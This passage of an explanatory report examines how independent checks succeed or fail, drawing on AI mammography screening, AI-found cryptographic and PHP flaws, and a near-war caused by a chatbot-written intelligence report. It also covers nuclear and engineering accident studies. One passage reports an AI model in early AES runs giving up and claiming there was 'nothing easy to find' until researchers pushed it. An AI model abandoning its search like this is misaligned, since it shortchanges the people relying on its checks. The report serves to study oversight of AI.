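A margin of 20% may also be less strict than it appears. If the Swiss proportions applied in Sweden, radiologists could have seen only 31% of the interval cancers on the earlier images. If the number of invisible cancers stayed the same, an 18% rise in all interval cancers would then mean that radiologists had missed 58% more of the visible ones. Such a large rise is unlikely, since the trial's best estimate was a fall, but counting cancers that nobody could have seen makes it harder to detect a change in how well people read mammograms.

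The result also applies only to AI sorting, AI support and human reading used together. It does not show that a single radiologist without AI would do as well as two, nor how much of the extra detection came from AI support and how much from directing the second reader to the riskiest images.

The trial was too short to measure deaths from breast cancer. It used the interval cancer rate instead, which its senior author, Kristina Lång, calls "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. This is reasonable because interval cancers are often aggressive. But we can expect fewer deaths on this basis only if AI lowers the interval cancer rate, which MASAI did not establish.

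Updating the software changes which women get a second reader, so MASAI's results may not apply exactly after an update. MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, the update would therefore halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist reads. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

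England is now running an even larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

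## AI as a checker, and people as checkers of AI

The radiologists in the MASAI trial used AI to look for breast cancer, which they already knew how to recognise. In 2026 AI also helped find serious flaws that specialists had overlooked, one in a proposed cryptographic standard and two in software that runs much of the web. Meanwhile, people increasingly had to check AI-produced work.

### HAWK: a weakness that reviewers missed

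HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message. Its designers, including Leo Ducas of Leiden University, wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most signature schemes now in use. They submitted it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had called for such schemes in 2022.

NIST publishes candidate digital signature schemes so that anyone can look for weaknesses. It chose which ones to keep based on public feedback and its own internal reviews, according to *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026). HAWK was one of nine that advanced on 14 May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). But NIST warned that HAWK's "relatively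 novel security assumptions" needed a more complete understanding, as quoted in the pqc-forum mailing-list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

The following month, the AI company Anthropic told HAWK's designers that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model read the published research, reasoned about the mathematics and ran computations. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It was supervised by one researcher with a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this type of cryptography, who mainly gave advice on project management.

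The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For a small version of the scheme, it cuts the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Full-size keys would still be impractical to break.

One copy of the model had rejected the crucial idea as infeasible. A second copy, with identical training, corrected this mistake because it worked through the idea instead of accepting the first copy's verdict. The two eventually agreed that the idea worked.

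Other cryptographers could confirm the result by running the code. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by an outside cryptographer, reports that the code takes a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of its publication on 28 July. The designers, who had known about the attack for weeks, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication. Nobody had deployed the scheme. Doubling the key size would restore its security but remove the efficiency that made it attractive.

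The attack on HAWK is weaker evidence than it may seem that AI can find flaws people cannot. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, believes only a modest step was missing. Another person reached similar results later that week, although knowing that a weakness existed may have helped. Cryptography Engineering adds that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the flaw was hard to find but its difficulty was below 1. The reviewers may mainly have lacked time for this one design, which Anthropic could make up for with computing power.

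### Two flaws in PHP

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Its source code is public, so maintainers and outside programmers have been able to inspect it for about three decades. The security firm Quarkslab audited some of its most critical parts in 2024.

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The maintainers evidently accepted that the flaws were real, and attackers confirmed this within days by breaking into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK reported no sign of mass exploitation as of 26 October.

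News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme, but these AI audits had exposed latent failures in software already in use, so website owners had to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws.

Publishing code lets many people check it without making any of them responsible for a particular part. This could plausibly lead to social loafing, but the flaws may also have been hard to spot or outside what Quarkslab examined.

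### When checking takes longer than finding

Anthropic's second result, on the encryption standard AES, was much harder to confirm than the attack on HAWK. AES, which NIST adopted in 2001, scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer. Mythos found an attack on a seven-round version that Anthropic estimates is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one of its type. The attack is still far too slow for anyone to test by running it.

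The model found the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, partly because they first had to learn the cryptography. The blog Cryptography Engineering still questions whether the full speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. It also notes that computer-checked proofs can help, but an expert often has to confirm that the theorem proved is the right one.

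The AES work also suggests that an AI can absorb the assumptions of the people it is meant to check. In early runs, the model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. Researchers had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. Models learn from human writing, which includes experts' opinions about which designs are safe. If a model stops searching because of those opinions, it will miss some of the same flaws the experts miss.

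In December 2026, Claude produced a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The standards remain secure against it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).

### Eight per cent, 14 or 24

If people and AI tend to miss different things, even a mediocre AI can be a useful second checker. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. He was responding to researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified more than 70% of hazards in a test. In his view, the important figure is the number of hazards that both the model and its user miss.

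Radpour gives the example of a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 40%. He multiplies the two rates and concludes that the pair would miss 8%. For a tired person who misses half the hazards and an AI that misses 30%, he gets 15%.

The calculation applies the product rule to illustrative inputs, and that rule requires the errors to be independent. Radpour expects the errors of people and AI to be largely unrelated because a language model does not get tired or grow used to a danger after months of routine work. This is a good argument about lapses of attention, but it is less convincing about hazards that people miss because their training barely covered them, since a model may have learned from the same books. Radpour acknowledges that the greatest danger arises when people defer to a wrong answer from an AI.

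The table applies Swain and Guttmann's dependence formulas to the same two miss rates to show how much the 8% could change. Because the rates differ, the result depends on who checks first.

| Dependence | Both miss, person first | Both miss, AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8% | 8% |
| Low | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| Moderate | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| High | 14% | 24% |
| Complete | 20% | 40% |

Suppose there are 100 hazards and dependence is high, so the second checker repeats half of the first one's misses. If the person goes first, she misses 20. The AI repeats ten of those misses, then checks the other ten independently and misses four, so 14 hazards get past both.

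If the AI checks first, it misses 40 hazards. The person repeats 20 of those misses, then checks the other 20 herself and misses four, which leaves 24 missed hazards. Working alone, she would have missed only 20. The pair does worse because she assumes there is no hazard where the AI flags none, and so misses some that she would otherwise have noticed. With these miss rates, adding the AI increases the number of missed hazards once she repeats more than three-eighths of its misses.

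Swain and Guttmann devised the formulas for people, so the formulas show only what could happen with AI. But in the circuit-board experiment, students seemed to miss more after a robot's inspection, which gives some reason to take the last column seriously.

Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that the combination helped. To test whether the clinicians' and the AI's errors were independent, we would also need the AI's own miss rate. If the AI alone missed 30%, for example, the product rule would predict a combined error rate of only 6.6%.

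### Measuring the pair

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers software that one person or model writes and another reviews, and proposes measuring the reviewer's independence from the writer instead of assuming it. The paper treats independence as a property of the pair. The same reviewer may be nearly independent of one writer and strongly dependent on another.

The proposed measure compares two miss rates:

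ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the author's own flaws ÷ reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently.

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the reviewer is especially likely to miss this author's mistakes. If a reviewer misses 20% of the planted flaws but 50% of a coding model's own flaws, the ratio is 2.5. A similar ratio for two checkers is the share of errors both miss divided by the share the product rule predicts. In Radpour's example, the 14% and 24% under high dependence correspond to ratios of 1.75 and 3.

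The measure depends on planting realistic flaws. If the planted flaws are easier to spot than the author's real ones, the ratio will exceed 1 even if the reviewer and author share no special blind spot. Ghanem therefore recommends reporting results separately for each type of flaw and measuring again whenever the author or reviewer changes its model.

This would be an important addition to the tests of independence that NRC officials used at Diablo Canyon. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a widely used software standard, has three tests of a reviewing organisation's independence from the developer: technical, managerial and financial. Two firms could pass all three while using the same AI model, or models trained on the same public code, and checking reporting lines or shareholdings would not reveal it.

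Most existing measurements compare one AI with another. Ghanem describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that covered 224 programming problems and 12 models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five captured less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. This trend could make a newer model a better checker by itself but less useful when added to another model.

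Ghanem reports no ratio for a person paired with an AI and presents no new experiment. The paper's evidence that people and AIs make different errors is indirect. For instance, slightly altered images that reliably fool image-recognition software affect people much less, and only when people have very little time to look. On the other hand, Perry and colleagues found that people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced less secure programs but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem predicts that a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict before forming an opinion will be less independent than one who sees it afterwards, but leaves this for others to test.

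Researchers can already measure what share of errors AI misses by planting known errors for it to find. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 US government competition, automated systems working without human help together found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, missing 14%. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. To estimate what people and machines would catch together, the organisers would have needed human experts to search the same programs separately.

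### The report about the Chinese ship

People who check AI's work can also fail because they do not know that an AI produced it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such a case. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

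According to the article, which nuclear-news (2026) republished, a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

The military planned to intercept the ship. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at how the analyst had produced the report. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the report was mistaken about the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

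A human check did stop the operation, but very late. The commanders and crews who received the report did not check the cargo independently, because they all relied on the same report. The organisations at the Florida bridge similarly relied on FIGG's assurance about the cracks. Asking more people to read the report would probably have added little, since its format gave them no reason to doubt it. The officials who found the error went back to the report's source.

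Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this kind of problem "uncertainty laundering", in which a weakly supported answer loses its signs of doubt as it becomes a polished document. In the ship case, the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw a chatbot's reply might have asked for evidence, but military officials were used to trusting a standard intelligence report.

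The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no figures. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying information from these tools.

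Pressure to work faster may weaken such checks further. Several sources said young analysts were more likely to trust AI without question, and some older officials thought AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. This goes further than the automation bias in the Berlin experiments, where most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not looked at the evidence against it.

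### Searching and drafting for nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have so far presented AI mainly as a way to handle documents. Patel (2026) notes in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* that the industry has decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance. Davis-Besse shows why better searching could help, since the warnings about boric acid were already on file.

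The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was an early user of AI. In November 2024 PG&E announced that the plant would use software from a start-up, Atomic Canyon, to search and summarise its records. The software does not control the reactor, and staff remain responsible for decisions. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that uses existing material to draft engineering and safety reports for licence applications. Engineers are meant to review and correct the drafts. The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 covers possible uses by its own staff and how to assess AI that plants want to adopt.

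Developers stress that these uses are limited. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, told the news organisation CalMatters in 2025 that he would not want AI running a nuclear plant at present. In the same article, Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society doubted that plants would stop at document searches. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to using AI to make licensing faster in its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argued that preparing a safety case is part of the engineering, so treating it as paperwork to speed up could weaken safety.

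How well people can check AI's work depends on the task. An engineer who compares a drafted paragraph with its source should catch a wrong number, but the comparison won't reveal an error in the source itself, such as the wrong air conditioner weights at Diablo Canyon. Search errors are harder to notice because the engineer sees only the documents the software found. Unless she searches another way, she can't tell whether the software missed a report or the report never existed.

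Licensing adds a further risk. If an applicant drafts a safety report with one model and the regulator's staff use a related model to look for gaps, both models may miss the same hazard. The usual records would still show an independent review, because the applicant and regulator are separate organisations and people at both would have signed off the work.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Remote biometric systems identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on camera with a database. The checkers must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

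The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that recognises its owner. EU or national law may also set aside the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This exception could exclude some of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

The original starting date was 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

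Both people must agree, so either can stop a false match. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, the product rule predicts that 4% will get past both. Under high dependence, the figure is 12%. Dependence is likely because face-recognition software picks the most similar faces in its database, so its false matches are often lookalikes, which are hard for anyone to reject. Both people also know that the system has proposed a match, so automation bias could affect them in the same way.

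The Act allows a weak version of the check. Its introductory text says the person operating the system can be one of the two checkers, and suggests that automatic logs may be enough to record their separate confirmations. A log can show that two people clicked at different times, but not that each compared the faces carefully or that the second did not know the first one's answer. Hospital records of double-checked medicines have the same limitation.

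*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists what a person needs to oversee an AI system well: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The two-person rule provides the power, since no one can act on a match until both reviewers confirm it. Knowledge is harder to guarantee, because a blurred image may not contain enough detail for even competent reviewers to tell two similar people apart. Reviewers' control over their own actions includes the ability to stay attentive, which Sterz and colleagues note can fail when the work is dull.

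The rule also applies only when the system identifies someone, so it can prevent action on a false match but does not require anyone to look for people the system failed to recognise.

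## What the cases share and how typical they are

The AI Act's two-person rule will work best if the two people tend to miss different things. In the main accidents and near misses described so far, the checkers usually had something in common that made them likely to miss the same things.

| Case | Who checked | What they had in common | How long the fault lay hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
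| Three Mile Island | Operators on successive shifts | No systematic check of valve positions | Unclear | The accident |
| Diablo Canyon | PG&E, its contractors and the NRC | Drawings and data handed from one to the next | Several years | PG&E reported a wrong drawing; outside engineers then recalculated the design |
| Florida bridge | Louis Berger, the state and other reviewers | None of them calculated the joint's strength | About a year after certification | Cracks, then the collapse |
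| Davis-Besse | Plant staff, the owners' group and the NRC | The belief that boric acid would do little harm to hot steel | About six years after the first rust-coloured deposits | A nozzle that tipped over during repairs |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, the FAA and foreign regulators | Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react | Two years and seven months after Boeing strengthened MCAS | The Lion Air crash |
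| Sellafield | A laser gauge, then workers measuring by hand | Little, but workers treated the hand check as a formality | Up to three years | An employee who noticed repeated figures |
| Report on the Chinese ship | Military officials and crews | A single report, written with AI | Until just before the planned boarding | Officials who asked how the analyst had produced it |

At Diablo Canyon, at Sellafield and in the ship case, people looked at evidence that the original checkers had not used and found the fault before it hurt anyone, whereas the discovery at Davis-Besse was luck.

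The checks also failed in different ways. Some problems were hard to see with the means available, such as the corroded steel under the crust at Davis-Besse. Others were outside the scope of the review, such as the errors in the bridge's joints. At Sellafield the check could have worked, but workers did not always do it. In Florida people saw warnings for days, and at Davis-Besse for years, without finding out what they meant.

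A single case can involve several of these failures. The review of the bridge was too narrow to catch the problem with the joint, and after the joint cracked, nobody outside FIGG worked out whether it could hold. Any count of accidents by cause therefore depends on how far back the investigator traces each one.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators study errors that got past every safeguard. If checkers in one industry miss 1% of dangerous errors and checkers in another miss 20%, every accident report in both industries will still describe checks that failed. Such reports can show how checks fail, but measuring how often they fail also requires a count of the errors that checkers caught. Few organisations keep such a count, since an engineer who corrects a colleague's sum before the drawing leaves the office has little reason to report it.

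Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable once one knows it, distorts the evidence further. The Swiss radiologists who re-examined old mammograms knew that every woman had later developed cancer, and accident investigators also know the outcome when they review the records. A fairer test would mix records from plants that had accidents with records from plants that did not, and ask reviewers who did not know the outcomes to identify the dangerous plants.

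Broader records of events at nuclear plants partly correct for this, because they include many faults that harmed nobody. They cover only one industry, though it keeps unusually detailed records.

### How long faults stay hidden

For the Swedish survey of 1980 to 1997, Lydell looked for cases in which someone had left a valve, switch or other part of a safety system in the wrong position. He found well over 300 and listed 95. His chart of detection times covers 56 events:

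| Time before detection | Events |
|---|---|
| Up to a day | 26 |
| One to 30 days | 16 |
| 30 days to a year | 9 |
| More than a year | 5 |

Nearly half of these faults lasted no more than a day, but a quarter lasted more than a month. At one plant, both lines of the system that sprays water into the containment building had been unusable since before the reactor first ran because valves were closed. The valves' position indicators were also wrong, so a colleague who checked the indicators would not have noticed the problem.

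Some faults went undetected despite the checks meant to catch them. At the Comanche Peak plant in Texas in 1991, a valve stayed a quarter-turn open for two weeks even though someone had independently verified its position. At Catawba in South Carolina in 1994, valves in the emergency feedwater system stayed closed through three shift changes. Closed valves had disabled the same kind of system at Three Mile Island 15 years earlier.

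Lydell concluded that most plants, if not all, have at least one event a year in which a safety system is partly or wholly unavailable. None of the events he examined had serious consequences. Latent failures of this kind are therefore common but rarely lead to accidents.

The survey cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, because Lydell made spot checks of several databases and nobody counted the valves that staff had set correctly or the mistakes that a second person corrected immediately. The figures also leave out faults that nobody had yet found, so the true share of long-lasting faults could be higher.

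### How design faults come to light

Design errors are harder to notice than a misplaced valve, which is at least visible to someone walking past. Some of the earliest figures on them come from Denmark's Risø research centre. *Design Errors in Nuclear Power Plant* (Taylor, 1974) classified a year's reports of safety-related events, mainly from American boiling-water reactors. Of the 37 design errors, 21 were found during operation, 11 during maintenance or the testing that followed it, and only five during commissioning, when engineers test a new plant.

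The checks before operation may have been more effective than they look here. Taylor suspected that engineers had found many other errors during construction and commissioning but had not reported them, because they saw no bearing on safety.

Design errors also seemed more dangerous than equipment failures. Taylor judged 24 of the 37 design errors serious, compared with 11 of 51 equipment failures. He warned that some of the reports were written to publicise new kinds of failure, which would exaggerate the difference.

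A much larger study came from the European Clearinghouse, a network that European nuclear regulators set up to share lessons from operating plants. *Summary report of events related to design deficiency* (Stručić, 2017) drew on 774 reports: 297 from an international database, 218 from Germany, 156 from the United States and 103 from France. In the international database, design faults were most often discovered through an event with actual consequences, and the share discovered this way grew between 1990 and 2013. Reviews found more than half of the faults in the American database, and reviews and maintenance found a much higher proportion in France and Germany than in the international database.

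Stručić infers that these three countries have better ways of finding design faults, but differences in reporting could also produce this pattern. American plants must report certain conditions by law, while the international database collects events that could be relevant to plants elsewhere. An event that did damage is an obvious candidate for that database, but a fault an engineer found at a desk may never reach it. Analysts also picked the 774 reports for the lessons they offered, so the proportions do not describe design faults in general.

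Successful checks do sometimes leave a record. Lydell searched American reports from 1994 to 1996 and found about 200 in which independent safety evaluations, or investigations of earlier events, had revealed faulty procedures or conditions that nobody had analysed. That is twice the number of misplaced parts he listed, but the two searches covered different faults and different years, so their totals can't be used to estimate how often checks succeed. The reports do show that later reviews can find faults that earlier ones missed.

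### Small errors that add up

*Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), produced by an Idaho government laboratory for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined 48 of the more dangerous events, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. Human error played a part in 37 of them. Those 37 events involved 270 errors, or about seven each, and 220 of the errors (81%) were latent.

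Most of the errors were too minor to cause an event alone. In January 1996, slushy ice threatened the cooling water at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The line meant to warm the water intake was badly designed, engineers had not properly tested their assumptions about icing, and the plant had not acted on industry warnings. The team estimated that such an event had about a 1 in 190 chance of leading to core damage, the highest figure in the study.

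A rough comparison of the study's error categories suggests that neglected warnings were about as common as inadequate checks in this sample. Inadequate engineering reviews account for 19 errors, poor testing of design changes for nine, and poor testing after maintenance for six, a total of 34. Plants' failures to learn from experience or correct known problems account for 33 errors, and such failures appeared in 41% of the events.

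Those shares probably do not hold for all events, because the team chose well-documented events in which human performance was likely to matter. It also ignored what people did well, although operating crews ended all 37 events safely. If the team had counted good decisions as carefully as bad ones, the crews would have looked much more reliable.

Taylor had noticed the same clustering of errors in 1972 reports from two American reactors. Incidents with one failure were about 25 times as common as incidents with six. If failures were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening, the ratio should have been 10 billion. Even with a 10% chance, it should have been 100,000.

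Part of the explanation is that plants do not report trivial single failures. Safety equipment also stands idle until something else goes wrong, so a real emergency can reveal several latent failures in it at once. A reader of Taylor's draft objected that such failures are not independent, because one event triggers them all, and Taylor agreed. The original mistakes may be unrelated, but their consequences occur together, which is another reason multiplying failure rates underestimates the risk.

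### Perrow: accidents as a normal product of the system

Three Mile Island prompted the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that some systems will have serious accidents whatever safeguards they have. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next with little time to step in. Extra safeguards may not solve the problem, because they add more parts that can interact.

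The 737 MAX fits this description well. One faulty sensor activated MCAS and set off misleading alarms, and the pilots had only minutes to work out the connection. Three Mile Island fits too. The Florida bridge does not, because its joint was too weak for a load that engineers could calculate, and they had 19 days to respond to the cracks. Davis-Besse does not fit either, because there were years to respond. Perrow thought that failures of single components were more common than accidents of his type, so his theory is compatible with the table but explains only a few of its rows.

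The wider records also count against a strong version of the theory. Taylor found incidents with as many as nine separate failures, yet as far as he could tell, none came close to the worst accident the plant was designed to withstand. He credited the use of different kinds of safety system. But such records cannot rule out rare disasters, and the Three Mile Island accident happened five years after he wrote.

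### Sagan: safeguards that backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added safeguard can introduce a new common-cause failure, for example if one of the extra guards secretly works for terrorists. People may shirk because others share the job (social loafing). And an organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

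Sagan illustrates the first danger with aircraft engines. To see the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a plane can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a fire that destroys the plane. The table gives the approximate chance of losing the plane per 100,000 flights.

| Engines | All engines stop | Fire in any engine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
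| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4 | 4.0 |

The third engine makes the plane much safer, but the fourth makes it slightly less safe because the fire risk it adds is greater than the other risks it removes.

Something similar happened at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966. According to an account that Taylor reproduces, builders had lined part of the reactor vessel with zirconium sheets late in construction, bypassing the usual quality assurance, after a government advisory committee worried about melting fuel. A sheet broke loose and blocked the coolant, and two fuel assemblies melted. Engineers eventually concluded that the sheets had been unnecessary.

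In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation where managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. Common-cause failure made security rise at first and then fall, and social loafing made the fall worse. Overcompensation did not cause a fall by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-cause failure. However, the ability to supervise guards stays fixed in the model as their number grows, so infiltration becomes steadily easier. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it does not show that real sites behave this way.

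Other specialists disagreed about how widely Sagan's argument applies. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, held that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. Among other things, he doubted whether guards are redundant at all, since a single guard may be unable to do the whole job. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought Sagan had clearly shown that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance. Bunn added that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

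The table supports Bunn's broader reading. In Florida, the state's own reviewers did no calculations and noted that a peer review would verify the design. Boeing relied on a single sensor partly because it counted pilots as a safeguard, which resembles overcompensation. But these cases mostly show that an extra safeguard achieved less than people expected. To show that a safeguard backfired, as one did at the Fermi reactor, we would need to know that the system would have been safer without it. Without a planned peer review, Florida might have checked the joint itself, or it might have approved the bridge anyway.

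### Downer: what nobody could have known

John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation and nuclear safety, argues that some accidents happen because a reasonable engineering belief turns out to be false. Tests and calculations always simplify the real world, so even flawless engineers will sometimes be wrong. A second checker can't help if the relevant knowledge does not yet exist.

In each case, somebody knew or could have worked out what was wrong. Davis-Besse seems the closest to an exception in the table, because three organisations shared a mistaken belief about corrosion, but experiments had contradicted that belief in 1987. The FIU bridge design did not satisfy a standard formula, and a test pilot had shown in 2012 that a slow response to MCAS could be catastrophic.

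Downer could fairly reply that this is hindsight. Engineers rely on thousands of assumptions and learn which neglected experiment mattered only after an accident. The choice of cases is also biased against his view. We learn little about checking from accidents that no checker could have prevented, so few of them would appear in a table like this one.

The surveys give a slightly better idea of how common such failures are. Taylor attributed six of the 37 design errors he studied to phenomena unknown at the time, 12 to oversight and ten to errors in calculation, though he called his classifications largely guesses. Nearly half of the American reports in Stručić's study concerned conditions that the original designers had not analysed, but reviewers found many of the American faults before they did any harm. Although knowledge may have improved since the plants were designed, faults that a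 review can find are not permanently undetectable. Downer is probably right about some failures, but most recorded ones seem to have more ordinary causes.

### Organisations that seem to make redundancy work

From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and, once it was operating, Diablo Canyon.

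On an aircraft carrier, many people with different jobs watch each landing and talk about it constantly, and even a junior sailor can stop the landing. The researchers argued that redundancy works in such places because people look for trouble, report their own mistakes and defer to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. This answers Sagan's point about shirking, since overlapping duties need not make people careless.

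Some of the evidence is consistent with this. An alert employee exposed the copying at Sellafield, and operating crews recovered from all 37 events in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study. The meeting about the cracked bridge had plenty of people but lacked the other conditions, because only FIGG had calculations and the rest deferred to it as the designer.

In a preliminary survey, however, Lydell found no significant difference between good and poor performers in how often latent failures recurred. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer while acid was eating through its reactor head. The NRC's rating did not measure the habits the Berkeley researchers described, but the case shows that a plant with a good record can have a serious hidden fault.

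Their method also has the opposite selection problem from accident reports. They chose organisations that had so far done well, and some of those may have been lucky. If an organisation loses the label once it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to rate organisations by how they check their work and only then compare their accident records.

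## Ways to make a second check find more

Advice to behave like the crew of an aircraft carrier gives an organisation little procedure to follow, and narrower changes are easier to make. Managers can control what the second checker sees, which method the checker uses, whether checkers learn what they missed, and what happens when they object. Designers can also reduce the number of errors that need catching.

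### Hide the first answer

In a blind check, the second person works from the same source material as the first but does not see the first person's answer. For example, two nurses each read the prescription, work out the dose and write it down before comparing. If the doses differ, they go back to the prescription instead of deferring to whoever is senior.

Hiding the first checker's answer stops the second checker from copying a miss, which is the danger in the primed checks common on hospital wards. It doesn't make hard errors easier to find. In the invented example where 90% of errors are easy and 10% are hard, the pair misses 8.4% of all errors if the second checker repeats half of the first one's misses and checks the rest afresh. Hiding the first answer reduces this only to 6.8%. If every error were equally hard to find, the same change would cut the figure from 5.5% to 1%. Blind checking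 therefore helps most with easy errors that people overlook because they trust a colleague.

There is little direct evidence on how much hiding the first checker's result from the second helps by itself. Westbrook's team planted errors in its randomised simulation trial of 2026, but did not include primed checks, in which the second checker knows the first's result, for comparison. The independent checks in that trial also took about five minutes longer. Radiologists could check independently with less extra time, because software can withhold the first reader's verdict until the second has entered one.

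### Go back to the original inputs

Someone who reads a finished calculation tends to follow the author's steps and accept the starting figures. A second engineer who recalculates instead collects the weights, dimensions and requirements from their sources and works out the answer without looking at the original. This can expose a wrong input as well as a wrong sum, as it did at Diablo Canyon.

But it can cost nearly as much as doing the work the first time. Engineers can save money by recalculating only the few quantities that determine whether a structure stands, or by using a cruder method. At the Florida bridge, a line of trigonometry would have shown that FIGG's two forces on the joint were inconsistent.

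Recalculation also fails if the input is ambiguous, because two engineers who misread the same sentence can get the same wrong answer. Testing the object itself may then be better.

### Genesis: the test that engineers dropped

The American spacecraft Genesis collected solar wind particles and sent them back to Earth in a capsule. On 8 September 2004 the capsule entered the atmosphere over Utah, but its parachutes did not open and it hit the desert at 193 miles per hour. Enough samples survived that investigators expected scientists to meet most of the mission's goals.

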